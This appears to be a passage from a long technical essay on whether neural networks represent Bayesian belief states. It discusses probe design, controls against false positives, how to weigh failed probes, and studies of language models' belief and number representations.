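2 × (Tε + (T − 1)ρδ)

where ρ limits how much an error in that distribution can change the predicted value. The error in the belief doesn't appear in the bound at all, so a summary could be nearly perfect for control and useless for recovering the belief.

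Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020) apply the same idea to an agent's model of how the world works in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*. Planning algorithms often start with a rough estimate v of each state's value, then improve it by adding the immediate reward to the discounted average of v over the possible next states. Two models are value equivalent for a set of policies and a set of estimates if they produce the same improved estimates for every policy and estimate in those sets. The next state's probabilities matter only through averages of v, so many different sets of probabilities can produce the same result.

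Adding policies or estimates leaves fewer acceptable models. With S states, A actions, m independent policies and k independent estimates, the acceptable transition probabilities fill at most S(SA − mk) dimensions. If a world has 10 states and 3 actions, using 3 policies and 4 estimates leaves at most 180 dimensions. Increasing the number of estimates to 10 leaves zero dimensions, so only the true model is acceptable.

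These theories say how much detail each job requires. In the six-growl game, the requirements after the last growl are:

| What the memory must support | Leads it can merge | Classes left |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the best action | 2, 4 and 6; also −2, −4 and −6 | 3 |
| Predicting the reward for acting well | 2 and −2; 4 and −4; 6 and −6 | 4 |
| Predicting the reward for every action | None | 7 |
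| Predicting a seventh growl | None | 7 |

### Do trained networks discard the surplus?

These are minimum requirements, and a network can store more. Hennig, Romero Pinto and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of belief-like representations through reinforcement learning*, tested this with recurrent networks whose only task was to predict future reward. They simulated an experiment in which mice smelled an odour and usually received a drink 1.2 to 2.8 seconds later. In one version the drink always came. In another it failed to come 10% of the time, so the longer a mouse waited, the more likely it was that no drink would come.

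The exact belief covered 25 hidden states, while the networks had to output only one number at each step. After training, a linear probe on networks with 50 units recovered the beliefs with an R² of 0.61 in the first version and 0.67 in the second. On untrained networks it reached 0.38 and 0.41. Training on reward alone therefore made the networks' activity more like the belief, but much of the score came from the memory any recurrent network has of its recent inputs.

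Networks with only two units also learned to predict the reward accurately, but linear probes recovered much less of the belief from them. Hennig and colleagues conclude that a network needs enough capacity to become fully belief-like. However, the small networks may have held the belief in a form that linear probes miss. In this task, the belief depends only on whether the last event was an odour or a drink and how long ago it happened. Two units could in principle store both facts, and a linear probe would still miss most of the belief because the belief's 25 probabilities are curved functions of time. Testing the small networks with a nonlinear probe could show whether they had lost the belief or stored it compactly.

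They also tested the networks without a readout, by giving each one an odour or a drink and measuring how long its activity took to return to its resting state. The ideal belief takes longer to settle after an odour than after a drink, and the activity of every trained network did too, whatever the network's size. Untrained networks didn't show this pattern, even when they were large enough for probes to read beliefs from them. This is better evidence that training had shaped the networks' memory to fit the task than the R² is.

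Agents that choose actions also keep more than they need. In one of Lambrechts's tasks, a long corridor ends in a junction with a treasure to one side, and a sign at the start shows which way to turn. To act perfectly, the agent needs to remember only the sign, which is one bit. Yet in a corridor of length 50, no network earned the maximum reward with less than 5 bits of information about the belief, and the best network had about 6.5 bits of a possible 6.7.

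The extra bits describe the agent's position in the corridor. The agent doesn't need them to choose an action, but they help predict the value of each action, which is what these networks were trained to do. With future rewards discounted by 2% per step, a treasure worth 4 at the junction is worth only about 1.5 at the start.

Lambrechts also added variables that had no effect on the reward and gave the agent noisy observations of them. During training, the network's memory lost information about these variables, though never all of it. With four such variables, the memory still held more information about them than about the relevant part of the world, mainly because they varied so much. The decline continued long after the agent had reached the best policy, so how much of this irrelevant information a probe finds depends partly on when training stopped.

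These experiments measure how much information about the belief survives. They don't show whether a network merges the particular beliefs that call for the same action, as in the six-growl game.

### Training on reward and training on prediction

A network trained to predict observations should be more likely to keep different beliefs distinct. Kuo, Dabney and colleagues (2025) compared two kinds of recurrent agent in *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation*. One learned its memory and its policy from reward alone. In the other, the memory learned only by predicting the next observation and reward, and a separate part of the network used it to choose actions. The tasks included the tiger problem, a version in which the tiger moves, and several games of choosing between slot machines.

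They used a comparison from *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (2020) that tests whether two machines can simulate each other. They trained one small network to predict the exact belief from the agent's memory and another to predict the memory from the belief. If the first network fails, the agent has lost part of the belief. If the second fails, the memory contains something the belief doesn't. Both networks were nonlinear, so they could handle many changes of coordinates.

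On the easier tasks, both kinds of agent earned close to the maximum reward, but the memory trained on prediction matched the belief better. In the tiger problems, the difference was clearest when predicting the memory from the belief. This suggests that the reward-trained agents had kept distinctions that the exact belief ignores, perhaps including the order of the growls, rather than discarding too much. Coordinates may explain part of the mismatch, because an agent's memory of a large lead is hard to predict from probabilities that are all close to 1.

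The reward-trained agents did fall short in a harder game with eleven slot machines. One of the first ten paid 5 and the others paid 1, while the eleventh paid very little but revealed which machine paid 5. The prediction-trained agents learned to try the eleventh machine and then use what it revealed. The reward-trained agents also learned to try it but didn't use the information consistently, and their memory matched the belief poorly in both directions. Here they seem to have failed to learn something useful, rather than discarded information they didn't need.

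When Kuo and colleagues also used the reward signal to train the predictive memory, the memory didn't match the belief any more closely. This supports their view that its better match came from prediction.

Even when a network is trained to predict, separating beliefs can reduce its loss very little. After six growls, the probability that a seventh would come from the left is 0.829 at a lead of 2, 0.849 at a lead of 4 and 0.850 at a lead of 6. Merging these leads, and likewise their mirror images, would increase the average prediction loss by only about 0.0002 nats. The network would need a great deal of training to learn to separate them, unless it also had to predict many more growls.

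Training on prediction can also waste capacity. Grimm and colleagues proved that when an agent can represent only some models, the one that best predicts the next state may give the wrong values even though another available model gives the right ones. In the room with the television, a small network trained on prediction might use much of its memory for the picture.

### A coarse belief or a state of the policy?

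On one view, a network whose memory contained only the three classes would still have a belief, just a coarse one. When the memory is in the "open the right door" class, the tiger is on the left 99.4% of the time. The class also covers a continuous range of probabilities, because expected reward is linear in the belief, so any mixture of two beliefs that favour opening the right door also favours opening it. This holds for any single decision with fixed payoffs.

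However, the boundaries of the classes depend on the payoffs as well as the evidence. If the penalty for finding the tiger were 1,000 instead of 100, opening a door at a lead of 2 would have an expected reward of about −20. The best agent would then decline to open a door at leads of −2, 0 and 2, so one class would include beliefs from 0.03 to 0.97, even though the evidence about the tiger would be the same.

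Another view is that the memory is only a state of the policy, which guides the agent's actions without representing the world. Suppose the agent sometimes learns that there is no reward behind either door. It should then decline to open either one, as it should when the growls are evenly split, so it could use the same memory state in both cases. That state would indicate only that neither door is worth opening, and would no longer represent the tiger's position.

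The three-class memory also doesn't let the agent update on new evidence as a belief should. If the agent unexpectedly hears two more growls, both on the right, it should now decline if its lead was 2 but still open the right door if its lead was 4. An agent that remembers only "open the right door" can't distinguish these cases.

But the policy view goes too far if it means that the memory carries no information about the world. An investigator who read the class could predict the tiger's position very well. The memory narrows down which probability distributions the agent's evidence could support, but it doesn't determine a single one, so it isn't a belief state in the strict sense.

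### How many tasks must the memory serve?

A third view is that the answer depends on the range of tasks the memory can serve. This was the main issue in an exchange under Nanda's post about Othello. One commenter imagined a version of the game in which the first player can press a button labelled "win". The best agent would press it and need no model of the board. The commenter argued that training on reward generally tends to have this effect, since an agent that has converged on the best policy needs to model only what affects its reward.

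Another commenter doubted that real networks are trained for long enough to converge, and pointed out that different networks can carry out the same policy with or without a model of the world. The first commenter largely agreed about big general-purpose models, saying they would probably keep most of what they know even if someone trained them to control a robot. But the commenter said a small model trained to copy the big one's behaviour on a single job would keep much less.

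The button is a sound example of what a policy needs, but it doesn't show what training removes. Lambrechts's networks still held irrelevant information long after they had found the best policy. The commenter's real example, the version of Othello-GPT trained on championship games, is also weak. Its board was harder to probe, but the network learned to predict human moves rather than to win, so this isn't evidence that maximising reward had removed anything.

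In the six-growl game, a few extra tasks can make the agent need the detail it discarded. Suppose someone tells the agent after the sixth growl that the penalty is now 1,000. An agent that remembers the lead can decline at a lead of 2 and open at 4, which earns about 7.4 per game. An agent that remembers only the three original classes earns at most 3.6. If the penalty might be 100, 1,000 or 100,000, the best policy distinguishes all seven leads, though the agent could still store the lead itself rather than a probability. Grimm and colleagues proved the same effect for models, where adding policies and estimates eventually rules out every model but the true one.

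Kuo and colleagues provide some evidence that a memory closer to the belief transfers better. They trained both kinds of agent on the moving tiger with growls that were right 70% of the time, then tested them without further training on growls that were right 80% of the time. The prediction-trained agents averaged −15.9 and the reward-trained agents −25.6. But the exact belief can't fully explain the difference, because an agent that had learned the 70% reliability would give each new growl too little weight. A better test of the third view would keep the growls the same and change only the payoffs, which would change the distinctions that matter without changing the correct belief.

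## How can one search for the right coordinates without inventing the belief?

Someone who probes a new network rarely knows whether it stores probabilities, log-odds, counts or labels relative to itself. Trying many targets makes it more likely that the right one is among them, but also that a wrong one will fit, either by chance or because the probe computes the belief itself. A search needs a sensible order and some controls to guard against such false fits.

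### Searching in order

The search should begin with the task, before anyone looks at the activations. In one task from Kuo and colleagues, an agent gets 40 plays across two slot machines, each with its own unknown probability of paying out. Bayes' rule shows that an ideal player must remember how often it has played each machine and how often each has paid, but not the order of the plays. After 40 plays there are more than 10²⁴ possible histories but only 12,341 possible sets of counts.

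The next step is to list the coordinates that make the update or the readout simple:

| Target for each machine | What it makes simple |
|---|---|
| Plays and wins | Updating, because each play only adds to the counts |
| Wins and losses | The same |
| Estimated payout, (wins + 1) ÷ (plays + 2) | Choosing the machine more likely to pay on the next play |
| Gittins index, a score that also counts the value of learning more | Making the best choice for the long run |

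Wins and losses are an affine change of coordinates from plays and wins, so a linear probe can't distinguish the two pairs, and only one pair needs testing.

Each target also implies a dimension and a geometry for the activations. If the network stores only the counts, its activations should vary in four dimensions, though they may curve through more dimensions of activation space. If it stores only the estimated payouts, they should vary in two, and one win in one play should look the same as seven wins in ten. Researchers can test these predictions against the activations before fitting a probe. Shai and colleagues tested factored beliefs this way, with 10 dimensions predicted for one code and 242 for the other.

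One should fit probes only after that, and give every target the same kind of probe, trained on the same layer and inputs with the same penalty on large weights. If one target gets a linear regression and another a softmax, a difference in their scores could come from the target or the probe. It also helps to calculate beforehand how far apart the scores should be. For example, when log-odds stay within ±2, the wrong choice between probabilities and log-odds still gives an R² of 0.995, so the experiment needs stronger evidence or a different design.

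*An Information-Theoretic Framework for Optimizing Experimental Design to Distinguish Probabilistic Neural Codes* (Kuo and Walker, 2026) does this calculation for a dispute in neuroscience. Some researchers think early sensory neurons represent only sensory evidence, while others think they represent the full belief, which also includes prior expectations. An experiment with a single prior can't distinguish these views. Kuo and Walker propose using two contexts with different priors, and they derive how much worse a decoder for the wrong quantity should do. The priors must differ enough to change the belief but overlap enough for the same stimulus to appear in both contexts.

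In the tiger problem, suppose a cue indicates whether the tiger starts on the left with probability 0.85 or 0.15, and both contexts are equally common. After one growl on the left, the belief that the tiger is there is 0.97 in the first context and 0.50 in the second. If the network stores only the growl, the best decoder gives 0.85 in both contexts. Averaged over all cases, its log loss is 0.145 nats higher than that of the correct belief.

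In a real network, the activations will often reveal the context too, and a probe trained on both contexts could combine the context with the growl. A stricter test is to train the probe in one context and apply it in the other. Within the first context, the belief's log-odds equal the evidence plus a constant, so a probe for the belief and a probe for the evidence fit equally well. In the second context, only the probe for the quantity that the network stores should still be right. Turn and heading are also natural ways to split the data for this test.

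The last step is to look at individual neurons and principal components (the directions in which the activations vary most) for patterns that no target explains. Nanda found the Othello relabelling from such a neuron. Looking only at the largest components is risky. In a language model studied by Dai and colleagues, a probe for the belief needed roughly 64 to 128 components to perform at its best, and small sets of components did worst in the middle layers. Any target found this way needs a test on new data, because the old data suggested it.

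### When the probe does the network's work

The history determines the belief, so a sufficiently flexible probe can compute the belief from anything that preserves the history. Sometimes even a linear probe is flexible enough. In the moving tiger problem, the tiger switches doors with probability 0.1 after each growl. After three growls, a linear regression on the growls themselves predicts the exact belief with an R² of 0.98. An R² of 0.98 from a probe on a network's activations would therefore not be evidence that the network had done any inference.

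Untrained recurrent networks can also preserve the history of their inputs. *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* attributes this to a "reservoir effect", in which a large random network maps nearly every history to a different internal state. For example, heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads should produce the same belief about a coin, but they may leave the network in different states. A nonlinear probe can learn which belief goes with each state.

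Predicting the memory from the belief exposes this, because the belief can't say which of the two histories occurred. Kuo and colleagues' results for the tiger problem, with growls that were right 80% of the time, show how much it matters. Each agent had a recurrent layer of 256 units followed by a narrow layer of four. The table gives mean squared errors:

| Agent and layer | Predicting the belief from the memory | Predicting the memory from the belief |
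|---|---|---|
| Trained on reward, recurrent layer | 0.0003 | 0.25 |
| Trained on prediction, recurrent layer | 0.0006 | 0.28 |
| Trained on reward, narrow layer | 0.0008 | 0.080 |
| Trained on prediction, narrow layer | 0.0031 | 0.029 |

The two columns are in different units, so only comparisons within a column make sense, and those in the second column are rough because the layers may differ in scale. The narrow layer trained on prediction is the best representation of the belief by the second column, though it would look like the worst if judged by the first alone.

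### Must a belief code discard its inputs?

Kalburge and Lengyel build this concern into their definition of a probabilistic representation. They use the term "readout fallacy" for concluding that a network computes a belief because a decoder can extract one.

Kalburge and Lengyel's main example is an earlier experiment by Orhan and Ma, who trained a network to estimate a quantity from two noisy cues. They then froze its hidden layer and connected it to a larger network that also received a third cue. The larger network combined all three cues optimally, which requires knowing how reliable the first two were, so the hidden layer seemed to hold a belief that included its uncertainty. Kalburge and Lengyel point out that a "copycat" hidden layer, which only passes on its inputs, would have done equally well.

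They therefore require a belief code to be sufficient and minimal. A sufficient code contains as much information about the belief as the input does, and a minimal code contains no other information from the input. They test sufficiency with a nonlinear probe for the belief and minimality with a nonlinear probe that tries to reconstruct the input. If the network has such a code, the first probe should succeed and the second should fail.

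They applied these tests to the three tasks described earlier. For cue combination and coordinate transformation (estimating the sum of two hidden quantities), the network received the activity of 100 simulated neurons as input and had one hidden layer of 200 units. For Kalman filtering, a recurrent network with 13 units tracked a drifting quantity for 40 steps, and the measurement noise varied from trial to trial.

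Each network had two benchmarks for comparison. One was a copycat, which for the tracking task stored the last 13 measurements. That is enough for a filter to match the full Kalman filter almost exactly. The other was an artificial layer that Kalburge and Lengyel built to represent the exact log-probabilities linearly. The trained networks failed on all three tasks:

| Task | Recovering the belief | Recovering the input |
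|---|---|---|
| Cue combination | Fairly accurate | About as easy as from the copycat |
| Coordinate transformation | Fairly accurate | About as easy as from the copycat |
| Kalman filtering | Worse than from either benchmark | Harder for older measurements, but still easier than from an ideal code |

As networks trained on the tracking task, the belief became harder to recover and the input became easier to recover, so the networks were moving away from a belief code. Making networks smaller didn't force them to compress well either. A tracking network with five units still failed, and cue-combination networks with fewer hidden units gave worse estimates instead of a more compact belief.

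Kalburge and Lengyel trained cue-combination networks on weak signals and tested them on stronger ones. The belief was easy to recover at first, but the networks later lost information about their uncertainty. By the end, the probe did about as well as a "mean-oracle", which always has the right best estimate but assumes the same uncertainty on every trial. The networks may therefore have learned only the best estimate rather than the full belief.

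One would expect this from networks trained only to give a best estimate. In cue combination, a network needs the uncertainty only until it has weighted the two cues by their reliability. In the tracking task, uncertainty is of some use at every step, because a good filter gives noisy measurements less weight, but it helps little with the settings that Kalburge and Lengyel chose. The best filter that gives every measurement the same weight settles at an average squared error of 0.363, while a Kalman filter that knows the noise on each trial reaches 0.345. The networks had to infer the noise, so tracking it could have reduced their error by at most 5%.

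Their conclusion that networks trained on such tasks don't generally develop probabilistic representations is therefore fair. It is weaker evidence about networks trained to predict observations, or about tasks where ignoring uncertainty greatly hurts performance.

### Can a network hold a belief and keep its inputs too?

A network could compute a belief and still fail the minimality test because it also keeps the evidence. For example, it might store both the list of growls and the log-odds, but use only the log-odds to choose a door. Transformers routinely keep their evidence.

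Kalburge and Lengyel distinguish two senses of representation. In the strong sense, the code contains the belief and has irreversibly lost everything else. In the weak sense, it may contain other information, as long as a linear readout extracts the belief and discards the rest. They note that keeping extra information can be sensible for an agent that doesn't know what its future tasks will require.

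The reply is right that recoverable inputs don't rule out a belief. But if a code may keep its inputs, the investigator needs another way to distinguish it from a copycat. The weak test, which uses the linear softmax probe, can do this only when the belief is hard to read from the inputs. It can't do so on cue combination, where the copycat also passes. On the other two tasks, the linear probe found little sign that training had produced a belief even in the weak sense.

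The weak test also depends on coordinates, so a tracking network that stored the mean and variance would fail it. Kalburge and Lengyel's strongest negative result therefore comes from applying the nonlinear probe to the tracking task. That probe can handle a change of coordinates, but it still recovered the belief less well from the trained network than from 13 raw measurements.

The minimality test has the opposite weakness, because a powerful probe may reconstruct the inputs from faint traces that no later layer could use. Kalburge and Lengyel acknowledge this and plan to vary the size of their probes.

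### Beliefs and recent-token windows in language models

Dai and colleagues faced the same problem in pretrained language models. Without further training, they prompted 12 language models with sequences generated by 75 hidden Markov models, which are sources like Mess3 whose hidden state changes at random and emits a symbol at each step. They then compared the language models' predictions with those of an ideal observer who knew the source. Most language models' predictions approached the observer's as the sequences grew longer, though some fell short or got worse on very long sequences.

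They then probed Qwen-3-1.7B, which has 28 layers of 2,048 activations each. They kept the principal components with the most variance and fitted a linear regression from these to the exact belief. For a source with three states and three symbols, nine components gave a good fit in the early and late layers. With 243 components, the fit was nearly perfect from layer 1 onwards, and the predicted beliefs formed a noisy version of the fractal that Shai and colleagues had found in a small transformer.

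A nearly perfect fit so early in the network is suspicious because the layer may only be recording recent symbols. Three symbols make 243 sequences of length five. If a layer recorded the last five symbols in enough detail, a linear probe could assign the right average belief to each sequence. That average is close to the exact belief when older symbols quickly lose their effect on it.

As a control, Dai and colleagues shuffled the beliefs among the training examples, refitted the probe and tested it on the true beliefs. This detects a probe flexible enough to fit any labels, but not one that computes the belief from recent symbols, because shuffling also destroys the relation between those symbols and the belief.

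A more direct test of the rival accounts probed for what simpler methods would compute. One method predicts the next symbol from the last symbol alone. Another weights each symbol in a short window, usually four symbols long, and learns the weights from the sequence. A third, the spectral method, estimates the source's behaviour from how often pairs and triples of symbols occur.

A probe's success can't show which coordinates the model uses, but an intervention can test this. For pairs of sequences, Dai and colleagues changed the activations on one so that a probe would output the other's value, then checked whether the model's top prediction changed to match.

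The probing and intervention results differed most for a source whose hidden state changed slowly and whose symbols were noisy. A probe could read the last-symbol prediction well, but changing that prediction had almost no effect on the model's output. Changing the windowed prediction had a stronger effect than changing either the last-symbol or the spectral one. The model's predictions also matched the windowed method's after 64 symbols, while the other two methods still lagged behind after 4,096. Dai and colleagues conclude that language models learn finite-window approximations and do not carry out optimal step-by-step inference.

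The evidence is good against the last-symbol and spectral accounts. It is weaker against the exact belief, because changing the activations to match a different exact belief also steered the model, both in this source and in an easier one. The windowed target also had an advantage because it consisted of the method's predicted scores for the next symbol, which are closer to the model's output than a belief about hidden states.

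Sequences that end the same way but begin differently would distinguish the two accounts. Suppose one agent is 97% sure that the moving tiger is on the left, and another is 97% sure that it is on the right. Both then hear growls from the left, right, left and right. The first agent should now be 41% sure that the tiger is on the left and the second 19% sure, but a method that uses only the last four growls must give both the same answer. If a probe trained on other sequences still recovered this difference, the last four growls alone couldn't explain its success.

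Dai and colleagues also found that in some cases the exact belief was readable but apparently unused. For the noisy, slowly changing source, the probe did well in layers 0 to 2. But when they replaced all the activations at the current position in one of those layers, the model's prediction didn't change to match. The later layers can still read the earlier symbols from other positions, so they probably recompute the information from those symbols instead of using the early copy.

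OLMo-2-1B, another language model, is a more extreme case. A probe recovered the belief well, but even replacing all the activations failed to produce the prediction that the belief called for. This is partly because the scoring compares the model's output with that prediction. Replacing everything at the last layer must give the same output the model would have given on the other sequence, so failure there means that its predictions on that sequence don't match the belief either. OLMo-2-1B made poor use of the belief that the probe recovered, which fits with OLMo models being the worst predictors in the study.

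### The minimum controls

Any claim to have found a belief should come with at least these controls:

| Control | Warning sign |
|---|---|
| Fit the probe to an untrained network of the same design | The score is almost as high as on the trained network |
| Shuffle the labels and refit | The probe still predicts well |
| Fit the same probe to the raw inputs | The activations add little to the score |
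| Leave some contexts out of the probe's training | The score collapses in those contexts |
| Correct for the number of targets tried | The best result is no better than a search of that size would find by chance |

A probe can often get much of its score from an untrained network. In Hennig and colleagues' reward task, linear probes on untrained networks reached about three-fifths of the R² they reached on trained ones. A network with completely random weights is also a rather easy control to beat. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) suggests other controls, including partly trained networks and networks with only one block of layers reset. These can show whether a score depends on the particular layers where the belief is supposed to be.

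For the raw-input control, the probe should receive at least as many recent inputs as the network could plausibly retain. Garg's analysis of Othello is a good example because it measured how much the network's activations added beyond a plain record of who had played where.

Correcting for the number of targets matters most in a search for coordinates, because the search involves trying many targets. The 2025 paper takes its title from a brain-imaging study that showed photographs of people to a dead salmon. A standard analysis found activity in the salmon's brain that seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs, because the researchers had tested many locations without correcting for the number of tests. The paper reproduces the effect with a randomly initialised BERT, an early language model. Some activations across its layers and principal components correlated "significantly" with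 whether a film review was positive.

Searching for a belief by testing eight targets in each of 28 layers takes 224 probes. If none of the targets were present and each test had a 5% false-positive rate, about 11 would still appear to succeed. Dividing the significance threshold by 224 would be safe but too strict, because neighbouring layers give similar results. A better method is to shuffle the labels, repeat the entire search and record its best score, then do this many times. If the real search scores higher than all of 99 shuffled searches, the probability of doing so by luck is 1%. The shuffling needs to keep contexts and sequences intact, or neighbouring steps will look more independent than they are.

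This correction only guards against targets that score well by chance. A wrong target can still score well on every new sample if it is closely related to the right one, as probabilities are to log-odds. To choose between such targets, an investigator should use one part of the data to find the target that scores best and another part to measure its lead over the rest. The lead should be about as large as the theory predicted, and it should appear in several networks trained from different random starts.

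Redefining the target freely can be as dangerous as using a powerful probe. In Othello, an investigator could swap the labels "black" and "white" on any subset of the 60 moves, which gives 2⁶⁰ possible labellings, or about a billion billion. Choosing the labelling that gives the best probe score would amount to training a much more flexible probe. Labelling pieces "mine" and "yours" is one of these options, but it follows from a rule of the game that anyone could write down without looking at the activations.

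## What does a failed probe show?

The controls in the last section guard against finding a belief that a network doesn't have. A failed probe can lead researchers to the opposite mistake, concluding that a belief is absent when the probe tested for it in the wrong form. A failure is still evidence that the belief is absent, and its strength depends on how often the probe would have succeeded if the belief were there.

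### Weighing a failure

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose an investigator is 80% sure, before probing, that a network holds a belief. The probe works only in some coordinates, so it detects a belief that is present half the time. When the belief is absent, it gives a false alarm 5% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the belief is present after a failure is

(0.8 × 0.5) ÷ (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.95) = 0.68

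The belief is still more likely than not. Now suppose a set of probes covers more coordinates and detects a present belief 95% of the time, with the same rate of false alarms. If the whole set fails, the probability falls much further:

(0.8 × 0.05) ÷ (0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.95) = 0.17

Trying more targets or using a more flexible probe raises both the detection rate and the false-alarm rate. A more flexible probe may compute the belief itself, and when more targets are tried, a wrong one may fit. If eight independent targets each have a 5% false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm is 34%.

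| Probe or set of probes | Detection | False alarms | Probability after a failure | Probability after a success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One linear probe | 50% | 5% | 0.68 | 0.98 |
| Several targets, corrected for their number | 95% | 5% | 0.17 | 0.99 |
| Eight targets, uncorrected | 95% | 34% | 0.23 | 0.92 |
| A very flexible probe | 99% | 90% | 0.29 | 0.81 |

A probe's false alarms mainly weaken the evidence from its successes. When the very flexible probe succeeds, the probability barely moves from 0.8, but its failure is strong evidence because it nearly always finds something. This is why the failure of Kalburge and Lengyel's nonlinear probe was stronger evidence than the failure of their linear one.

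Repeated probe failures can be weaker evidence that a representation is absent when they share a cause. If eight probes each had a 50% chance of detecting a representation and failed independently, the probability that it exists would fall from 0.8 to 0.02. But linear probes for black and white discs failed at every layer of Othello-GPT because they all tested the wrong coordinates, so the later failures added almost no evidence.

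An investigator can estimate a probe's detection rate by adding a representation of a known belief to real activations, in several coordinates and with realistic noise, and counting how often the probe finds it.

### What the pattern of failure suggests

How a probe fails can suggest what to try next. Each cause in this table is a hypothesis to test, and each has a rival:

| Pattern | Possible cause | Rival explanation | Test |
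|---|---|---|---|
| High but imperfect score | The target is a curved function of what the network stores | Noise, or a belief that is only approximate | See whether the errors follow a smooth curve that new coordinates remove |
| Chance on all the data, success on each part | A context variable, such as whose turn it is, reverses the code | Each part is easier to guess | Apply one part's probe to another part with the labels changed as predicted |
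| Success on marginals, failure on the joint belief | The network stores the parts separately | It has lost the correlations | Multiply the marginals, then probe for the remainder |
| Failure of every probe, good behaviour | The belief is in coordinates nobody has tried | The network keeps only what its decisions need, or solves the task another way | Change the task so that the missing detail matters |

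Probes for truth in language models have failed in a way that also depended on context. *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) tested two published methods for reading from a model's activations whether a statement is true, and both failed to generalise in very basic ways. *Truth is Universal* (Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, 2024) offered an explanation for one such failure, on negated statements. It found that true and false statements separate along one direction when affirmative and along a different one when negated.

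For example, let τ be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let p be +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. Suppose the activations contain τ along one direction and τp, equally strongly, along another. Among affirmative statements the two are identical, so a probe trained only on those may use their sum, τ + τp. This sum is always zero on negated statements, so the probe performs at chance. A linear probe trained on both kinds of statement would learn to use τ alone, so fixing the failure requires broader training data rather than a new target.

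Levinstein and Herrmann also made a wider, conceptual argument that these methods would be unlikely to measure a model's beliefs even if it had them. This explanation doesn't answer that argument, and neither does a direction that separates true statements from false ones.

### Numbers that seemed imprecise

Researchers have also revised a negative result about how language models store ordinary numbers. The numbers were in the prompt, so there was no uncertainty to represent, but the same question arises about what a failed probe shows.

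Zhu, Dai and Sui (2024), in *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly*, gave Llama 2 and Mistral models addition problems with numbers of 2 to 10 digits. They trained linear probes to predict the logarithm of each number. The predictions correlated very closely with the true values, but at every layer fewer than half were within 1% of the number. Probes with a hidden layer did not clearly do better. Zhu and colleagues left open whether the models used a nonlinear code or stored numbers imprecisely.

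The high correlation and the low accuracy are compatible because the numbers covered nine orders of magnitude. Over that range, a probe that is typically off by 10% still has an R² of about 0.9997.

In *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, Levy and Geva (2024) used models' mistakes as a clue to how the models represent numbers. When Llama 3 8B added seven numbers, most of its wrong answers were off by a multiple of 10 or 100. They also asked it which of two numbers was larger when only one digit differed. It was wrong 6% of the time when the units differed, 3% for tens and 8% for hundreds. A model that stored only a number's approximate size should have made the most mistakes when the units differed.

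They therefore trained a separate probe for each digit. Each probe used two weighted sums of the activations to place digit t at the point (cos 2πt/10, sin 2πt/10) on a circle, so 9 sits next to 0. On held-out numbers up to 2,000, the probes got every digit right 91% of the time in Llama 3 8B and 92% in Mistral 7B, averaged over all but the earliest layers. A probe that placed the whole number on one circle was right less than 1% of the time.

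That last comparison is weaker evidence than it looks, because neighbouring points are 36° apart on a circle of ten points and only 0.18° apart on a circle of 2,000. Probes for digits in other small bases are better evidence, because the points there are also far apart, yet most of these probes were right less than 20% of the time.

Levy and Geva also moved a digit's point to the opposite side of its circle, which should change the digit by five. Llama then gave exactly the intended number 10% to 15% of the time, compared with less than 1% for a linear edit of the whole value. The digit representations evidently affect the output, but most edits did not produce the intended number, and Levy and Geva say the model may store numbers in other ways too. Zhu and colleagues had already shown that pushing activations along the linear direction they found made the model's answer larger in up to 73%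 of cases. Together, these results support the finding that models use a linear code for approximate size but contradict the suggestion that they lack exact values.

Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, blamed the low scores on unsuitable probes. They studied input embeddings, the vectors that stand for tokens before the first layer. A probe built from waves of many frequencies identified held-out numbers between 0 and 999 almost perfectly in most of the models they tested. It scored zero when they shuffled the vectors among the numbers. In Llama 3 1B, they adjusted the four embeddings that the probe misidentified, and errors on additions involving those numbers fell from 17.6% to 13.0%. Four numbers are a small sample, but the change was in the predicted direction.

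The wave probe did poorly on one model, OLMo 2 32B, although that model got only 0.05% of additions and 0.37% of subtractions wrong.

In *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) applied the wave probes to the inner layers of six models and reached over 90% accuracy in most cases. They also tested numbers long enough to need several tokens. When they used TunedLens, a general-purpose tool that translates activations into predicted tokens, a model appeared to lose earlier pieces of such a number after two tokens and to recover them only half the time before that. The wave probe recovered the piece just before the current one 99% of the time. But its accuracy also fell to near zero by the fifth piece back, so only part of the apparent loss came from TunedLens.

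### Do networks that predict orbits learn mechanics?

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted the planets' next positions with an R² above 0.9999. To test whether it had learned Newton's mechanics, they trained it further to output the force on each planet, using 1% of the true values from our own solar system. Its force predictions were poor. They then repeated this with thousands of solar systems and searched for a formula that matched the network's output. Each sample of systems gave a different, meaningless formula, such as the cosine of the cosine of a mass. They concluded that the network behaved as if it used task-specific heuristics instead of one law.

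The search for a formula is the weaker part of this evidence. A light planet's mass has almost no effect on its orbit, so the network couldn't infer the mass from the positions. Vafa and colleagues gave the network two force values from each test orbit to compensate, but the comparison model that recovered Newton's law received the masses directly. The network's poor force predictions for our own solar system are stronger evidence, because Vafa and colleagues rescaled the forces within each of those orbits, which removes the effect of mass.

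They also ran a more general test, called an inductive bias probe. They gave each state of the world a label, trained the network further on a few labelled histories, and checked whether it treated histories alike when they led to the same state. They argue that this avoids the problem of coordinates, since it depends only on which histories share a state. This is true of the Othello version, where the labels were random, but in the orbital version the labels were linear functions of the masses, positions and velocities. A network that stored the same information in the form of each orbit's shape would have had to learn a nonlinear conversion from only 100 examples.

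The Othello version is limited in a different way, because a network can fail it while representing the full board. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the trained transformer scored 0.70 for treating histories with the same board alike, and an untrained one scored 0.71. Yet linear probes can read nearly the whole board from a similar network. Both results can hold if the network also keeps the list of moves and learns the new labels from that list. The test therefore measures what a network generalises from.

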